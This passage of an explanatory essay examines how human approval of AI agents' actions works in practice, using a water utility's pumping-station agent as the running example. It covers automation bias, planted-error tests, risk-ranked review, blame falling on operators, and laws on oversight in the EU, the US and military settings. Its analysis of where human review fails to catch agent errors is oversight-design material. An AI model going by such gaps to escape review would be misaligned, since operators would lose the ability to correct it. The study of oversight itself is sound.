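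The operator also needs evidence that does not come from the agent, such as a pressure gauge that the agent cannot recalibrate. Ideally, she should form her own view before seeing the agent's. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-ray images alone, then saw the AI's feedback and could change their answers. Wrong feedback reduced their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and students' accuracy by 9.6. These losses are much smaller than the 37 to 60 points in the mammogram experiment, but the tasks and participants also differed, so the order in which people saw the advice may explain only part of the gap. The waterworks could show the operator the readings, ask what she would do, and then reveal the agent's proposal, though this would take too long in an emergency.

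Adding a second approver may not help. *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulator study in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as single pilots. Participants did better when researchers warned them about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output. In another simulation, making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias.

The utility can also plant errors to keep operators alert and measure how many they catch. Airport security systems do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The approval software could occasionally show an operator a false request, block it whatever she answers, and tell her afterwards. If she catches 10 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate is probably between 27% and 73%, so the utility would need to combine results over several months. If one real request in 100 is wrong, adding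 20 false requests to every 1,000 real ones would raise the share of bad requests from 1% to about 3%. The software should stop the tests during an emergency.

The evidence that planted errors improve performance is encouraging but incomplete. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after seeing how their solutions had performed. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment with less encouraging results, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article argues for testing human oversight itself.

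The case for giving reviewers more time is weaker than it looks. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it, but those who found a defect also had to fix it, which takes time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes earlier evidence on time pressure and automation bias as mixed. An operator needs enough time to read the evidence, but making her wait ten seconds before she can click "approve" does not ensure that she reads it.

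### Reviewing every request or only the riskiest

If people review less carefully when they have more to review, requiring approval for every request can let more errors through than requiring it for only some. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are wrong, and an operator who reviews them all catches half of the errors. The utility could instead send her only the 100 riskiest requests. If those include 8 of the 10 errors, and she catches 90% of them because she has more time for each request, she catches about seven errors instead of five.

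| | Review all 1,000 | Review the riskiest 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the operator sees | 10 | 8 |
| Share she catches | 50% | 90% |
| Errors she catches | 5 | 7.2 |
| Errors that slip through | 5 | 2.8 |

Of the 2.8 errors, she reviews but misses 0.8, and the other 2 never reach her. Selection also makes errors more common among the requests she sees, at 8 in 100 instead of 1 in 100, which is another reason to expect her to catch a larger share.

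The result depends on the ranking. If *s* is the share of errors that the ranking sends to the operator, reviewing some requests catches more errors than reviewing all of them when:

*s* × catch rate when reviewing some > catch rate when reviewing all

If the reviewer catches 90% of the errors she sees when she reviews only the top 100, and 50% when she reviews everything, the shorter review catches more only if *s*, the share of errors in the top 100, is above 56%. With 10 errors, at least 6 must be in the top 100. If only 5 are, she catches 4.5 on average and 5.5 go uncaught, compared with 5 when she reviews everything. If the ranking is no better than chance, only one error is likely to reach her and about nine go uncaught.

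The result also reverses if a lighter workload barely improves her attention. With 8 errors in the top 100, her catch rate has to rise above 62.5% for selection to help. The results from Anthropic's testers show why a utility shouldn't assume a 90% catch rate. If she caught 17% of errors in the short list and 5% in the long one, selection would help, but almost nine of the 10 errors would still get through.

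A good ranking can save a lot of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's.

The agent's stated confidence is as poor a basis for this ranking as it is for deciding when to ask. An error count also leaves out how much harm each error does. The utility loses little if the two errors that never reach the operator are pump adjustments that waste £40 of electricity, but selection was not worth it if one of them bursts a £400,000 main. Irreversible and very costly actions should therefore go to the operator whatever their rank.

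The utility also needs to check the requests that nobody reviewed. Suppose an engineer examines a random 50 of the 900 afterwards. If the 900 contain two errors, she has about an 11% chance of finding at least one. If the ranking were no better than random, the 900 would contain about nine errors, and her chance would rise to about 40%. One sample without errors is therefore weak evidence that the ranking works, and she would have to keep sampling for months before she could trust it.

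## Who is answerable and what the law requires

The fourth premise of the argument for human approval of every consequential action is that someone must be answerable for the action, and that only a sign-off ensures this. A person is answerable if others can demand an explanation from her and, if it is poor, make her face consequences such as dismissal or damages, which nobody can do to an agent. Even an operator who catches few errors may matter after an accident, because the people who lost water can ask her why she approved opening the valve.

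### What a named person adds

In a 2004 article, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". The makers of a machine that learns cannot fully predict what it will do, so blaming them can seem unfair, but the people using it do not control it either. A sign-off appears to close the gap, because the log records which operator approved the action and when.

A reviewer's name on an approval means little unless she could have refused. To be able to refuse, she needs time, evidence that doesn't come from the agent, and a manager who won't punish her for a cautious refusal that turns out to be unnecessary. Without these, the log doesn't show who made the decision, only who clicked to approve it.

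The other reason for a sign-off is respect for the people affected. Suppose the private water company's agent proposes to cut off a family for not paying. A person can understand what it means to have a baby in a house without water, and many people would say the family is owed a decision by someone who understands that. This reason applies even if the agent never confuses two accounts.

This reason supports less than the premise claims. An operator who approves nearly everything gives the family little consideration, and they might be better served by a phone number for someone with the power to reopen the valve within the hour. The reason also applies mainly to decisions that single people out. Opening relief valve 3 at night, for example, may affect several streets, but it involves no judgement about anyone who lives there.

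### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

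One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. Misled by this and other readings, they cut back the emergency cooling. A presidential commission found serious faults in the training, the procedures and the design of the control room, in addition to the operator error that was easy to blame.

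In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had turned off the manufacturer's own emergency braking. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

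Vasquez was partly at fault. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and an attentive driver would probably have been able to stop. But she could not have restored the emergency braking, and the safety board also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages.

The operator at the waterworks could end up in a similar position. If a faulty sensor misleads both her and the agent, the utility can point out that she approved the opening, although it chose the sensor and gave her two minutes to answer. An opinion piece on Mondaq, which offers no measurements, argues that the most advanced agents are already beyond people's capacity to oversee because of their speed, opacity and dealings with other agents. If it is right about even some agents, requiring a sign-off for their actions would make people answerable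 for decisions they cannot judge.

### Holding companies to the limits they set

The alternative is to hold an agent's makers and deployers liable for its design and limits. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. Suppose a second pressure sensor costs £20,000 and would reduce the chance of a £400,000 burst over the life of the station from 10% to 2%. Blaming the operator gives her a reason to be careful, but she can't install the sensor. A utility that pays for bursts has a reason to install it, because it would reduce the expected loss by £32,000.

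*Who's Liable When Industrial AI Agents Go Wrong?* (Kuntz, 2026) also places responsibility for an agent's mistakes on the business that uses it, because the causes often lie in the agent's design, data and boundaries. Kuntz works for Augmentir, which sells industrial agents. He wants every agent to have a named owner and people to approve actions that affect operations or safety, and he would keep generative AI away from controlling equipment altogether. For Kuntz, approval is one of several protections, and the business is responsible with or without it.

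British law makes someone answerable for a self-driving car's decisions without requiring a person to sign off on them. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat of an authorised self-driving car is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives itself. A company must take responsibility for the car's driving before the car is authorised, and under an earlier law the insurer compensates anyone the car injures. The person must still take over when the car gives a proper warning. The government plans to have the full system operating in 2027.

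The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone whose basement floods because of a defective agent could claim from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. If the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove that the agent was defective or that the defect caused the damage, a court can presume the point if the claimant shows it is likely. The directive does not help the utility recover the cost of its burst main, because it covers losses suffered by individuals and excludes property used only for business. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so claims that someone operated an agent carelessly still depend on each country's law.

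Company liability has a weakness too. The supplier may blame the utility's settings, the utility the installer, and the installer the supplier. A signed rule reduces this problem by recording who chose the 40% cap, on what evidence, and when it expires. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) propose that meaningful human control requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it. By signing the rule, the chief engineer could meet that condition even for an opening she never saw. But if the supplier hid a flaw from her, she could become a crumple zone, so her signature shouldn't release the supplier from liability.

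Premise 4 is therefore false as a general claim. Advance approval can make a named person answerable, and the law can make a company answerable even when nobody signed. The premise is strongest for decisions about particular people, where a human decision may be valuable in itself. The law similarly distinguishes these decisions from others. The rules below are binding, unlike the security agencies' voluntary guidance, but few require approval of each action.

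### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and the Act's introductory text gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example. If the pumping station were in the EU, an agent that opens a relief valve to prevent a burst would probably count as high-risk.

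Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

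These powers let the operator intervene, but they don't require the agent to ask first. It could open the valve without approval, as long as the operator could understand what it was doing and stop it. The measures must also match the system's risks and autonomy, so a maker might decide that some actions need approval, but the article does not require approval for high-risk systems in general. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An operator who has a stop button but isn't allowed to press it would lack the necessary authority.

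The exception is remote biometric identification, which picks people out at a distance by features such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is close to a double sign-off, but the two people confirm only the identification, not any arrest or search that might follow. EU or national law can waive the requirement for a second person as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

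A second check catches fewer errors when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If each independently missed half of the false matches, only a quarter would get past both. But the second check adds almost nothing if both reviewers are fooled by the same resemblance in the same blurred image. This is why the word "separately" matters, and why a police force should not show the second reviewer the first one's answer.

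When police use such identification live in public places, the Act also requires prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority for each use. In a justified emergency, the police may start without it, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results. This lets an urgent action start before anyone has approved it, but it relies on being able to undo most of the harm, which a utility can't do after causing a flood.

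The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed them. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as water supply and biometric identification, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws regulate, such as lifts. The postponement does not affect the police authorisation rule, which has applied since February 2025.

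### Decisions about individuals

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 25, 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

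By default, the GDPR requires a human decision in each case, but under two of the exceptions a person has to be involved only if someone asks. A company relying on the contract exception to disconnect the family would have to show that automation was necessary. In November 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing this test so that a company could rely on the exception even if a person could have made the decision.

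Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the software recommends. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must meaningfully review it. The Court of Justice of the EU held on December 7, 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had calculated a score for a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

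Under the ruling, if the water company's agent ranks customers for disconnection and a clerk almost always follows the ranking, a court could treat the ranking as the decision and ignore the clerk's signature.

The US Department of Homeland Security has a similar internal policy. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that staff may not rely solely on AI output for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or refusals of government benefits. The revised policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive the ban where law and government-wide policy allow, so it protects people less than a right they could enforce.

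### Machines that move around a site

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces an older directive on January 20, 2027. It covers autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless forklifts and tractors. These machines must perform their essential safety functions without constant interaction with an operator.

Where relevant, they must also have a "supervisory function", which lets a person monitor the machine remotely without watching it all the time. The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, and an alert when a dangerous situation is developing or has occurred. She can use the function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. If the function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate. A forklift that loses its connection to the supervisor therefore can't keep operating, whereas a local agent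 at a pumping station might have to.

The regulation's general rules come close to defining bounded autonomy. A control system that changes its own behaviour or logic must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Software that performs safety functions must record data about its safety decisions, and the maker must be able to keep that data for a year. These rules do not require the supervisor to approve each movement.

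Under the original AI Act, machinery with AI safety components would also have had to comply with Article 14. The Omnibus agreement that EU legislators reached in May 2026 stops those duties from applying directly to machinery. Instead, it lets the Commission add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. A forklift maker can therefore work mainly from one law, but some of that law's AI requirements have not been written yet.

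### Medical devices that act by themselves

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before companies may sell them, under a system that Congress created in 1976. The highest-risk devices, including implanted defibrillators, need premarket approval, which requires the maker to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Once the FDA approves a device for a stated use, it can deliver thousands of treatments without a person approving each one.

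The agency has extended this to software that makes decisions. In December 2019 it authorised Control-IQ, the insulin controller used in the International Diabetes Closed Loop trial. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and tells a family doctor's office whether to refer the patient to a specialist. No specialist has to interpret the image first. In the trial that supported the authorisation, the software correctly identified 87% of patients with more than mild damage and 90% of those without it.

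Since 2022 the law has also let the FDA approve certain future changes to a device in advance. The maker submits a plan that describes what it will change, how it will test each change and how it will judge the effect. The maker can then update the device within the plan without another application, but there are limits on how far the software may move from the version the FDA reviewed.

A health professional's judgement can take the place of advance approval by the FDA for some software that advises them. Congress has exempted these programs from FDA regulation, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for the advice and does not have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover programs that analyse medical images.

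Official approval can also make the maker less answerable. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred a patient from suing under state law over the design of a balloon catheter that had burst in his artery, because the FDA had given the device premarket approval. Patients can still sue if a maker departs from the approved design, and the ruling doesn't generally protect devices that reached the market by less demanding routes. But a patient injured by a design flaw that the FDA missed in an implanted defibrillator may have nobody to sue over it. A legislature that relies on advance approval has to decide who compensates people when the approval was a mistake.

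### Weapons

Every difficulty in the argument is most severe with weapons. Killing someone is irreversible, and the demand for a person to decide is strongest here. But a missile may arrive in seconds, and an enemy can jam the connection used to request approval. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require sign-off for each use of force. The US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that human judgement can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a defined area for an hour may have exercised enough judgement, even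 if nobody approves the individual targets.

The directive relies on advance approval. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. A version with substantially different algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings needs a new review, much as the permission for valve 3 expires when the utility changes the model or the pipework. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator.

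Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. For these, the operator's choice of target replaces the senior officials' approval. Supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden attack are also exempt, as long as they aim at objects, such as incoming missiles, and not at people. The ship's gun in Schraagen's example would fall into this group. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent, though Congress must be told.

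Requiring a person to approve each shot would not have prevented one of the best-known failures. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an enemy missile. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and they chose to fire. A British inquiry found that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the computer.

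The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) of June 5 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by September 3, and reviewed every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by late November. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and intervene to correct it. It also keeps commanders accountable, but in a passage about civil liberties and privacy, not the choice of targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the whole "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to attacking it). Otherwise, software that chooses targets for many separate weapons may fall outside rules written for one weapon at a time.

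Congress may put the standard into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that a Senate committee completed in June. The draft would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and specify some of what it requires, including supervision by operators, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and records of how it selected its targets. It would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This ban is the clearest example in these rules of an action that nobody may delegate to an agent, whatever the agent's record.

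The draft is not law. The House passed its own version of the annual defence bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest over the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Negotiators were still working on a final text when Defense Daily published *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

Rules also depend on people to apply them. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.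 Such monitoring matters because advance approval relies on somebody noticing when a system is operating outside the conditions it was approved for. The division that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its 10 posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage.

The Pentagon is stricter about code. A code change can usually wait a day for a reviewer, but a response to an incoming missile seldom can. An instruction in force since September 8, 2026 requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical or security-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers remain fully accountable for the result.

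No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general law of war applies to them. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine in advance whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it reviews its own weapons.

Governments reached a compromise on autonomous weapons on November 21, 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but left open whether it will be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly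 short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision.

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Like the directive's exemption for defensive systems, this proposal treats attacking a missile differently from attacking a person. Unlike the directive, it would not allow an autonomous attack on a person even with an official's approval.

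### The rules compared

| Rule | Sector | What it requires of people | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI, including safety components in water and power supply | Ability to intervene: understand, override and stop the system | December 2, 2027 for listed uses; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Remote biometric identification | Approval of each match by two people, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities | December 2, 2027 |
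| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions about individuals | A human decision in each case, unless an exception applies; human intervention on request under the contract and consent exceptions | May 25, 2018 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Autonomous mobile machinery | Ability to intervene: monitor, stop, start or move the machine to safety | January 20, 2027 |
| US medical device law | Defibrillators, insulin controllers, diagnostic software | Approval in advance: the FDA reviews the device, not each treatment | In force since 1976 |
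| US Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons | Approval in advance by senior officials, and "appropriate levels of human judgment" in use | January 25, 2023; update ordered in June 2026 |
| Planned UN instrument | Autonomous weapons | Nothing yet | None; governments have until 2028 to develop it |
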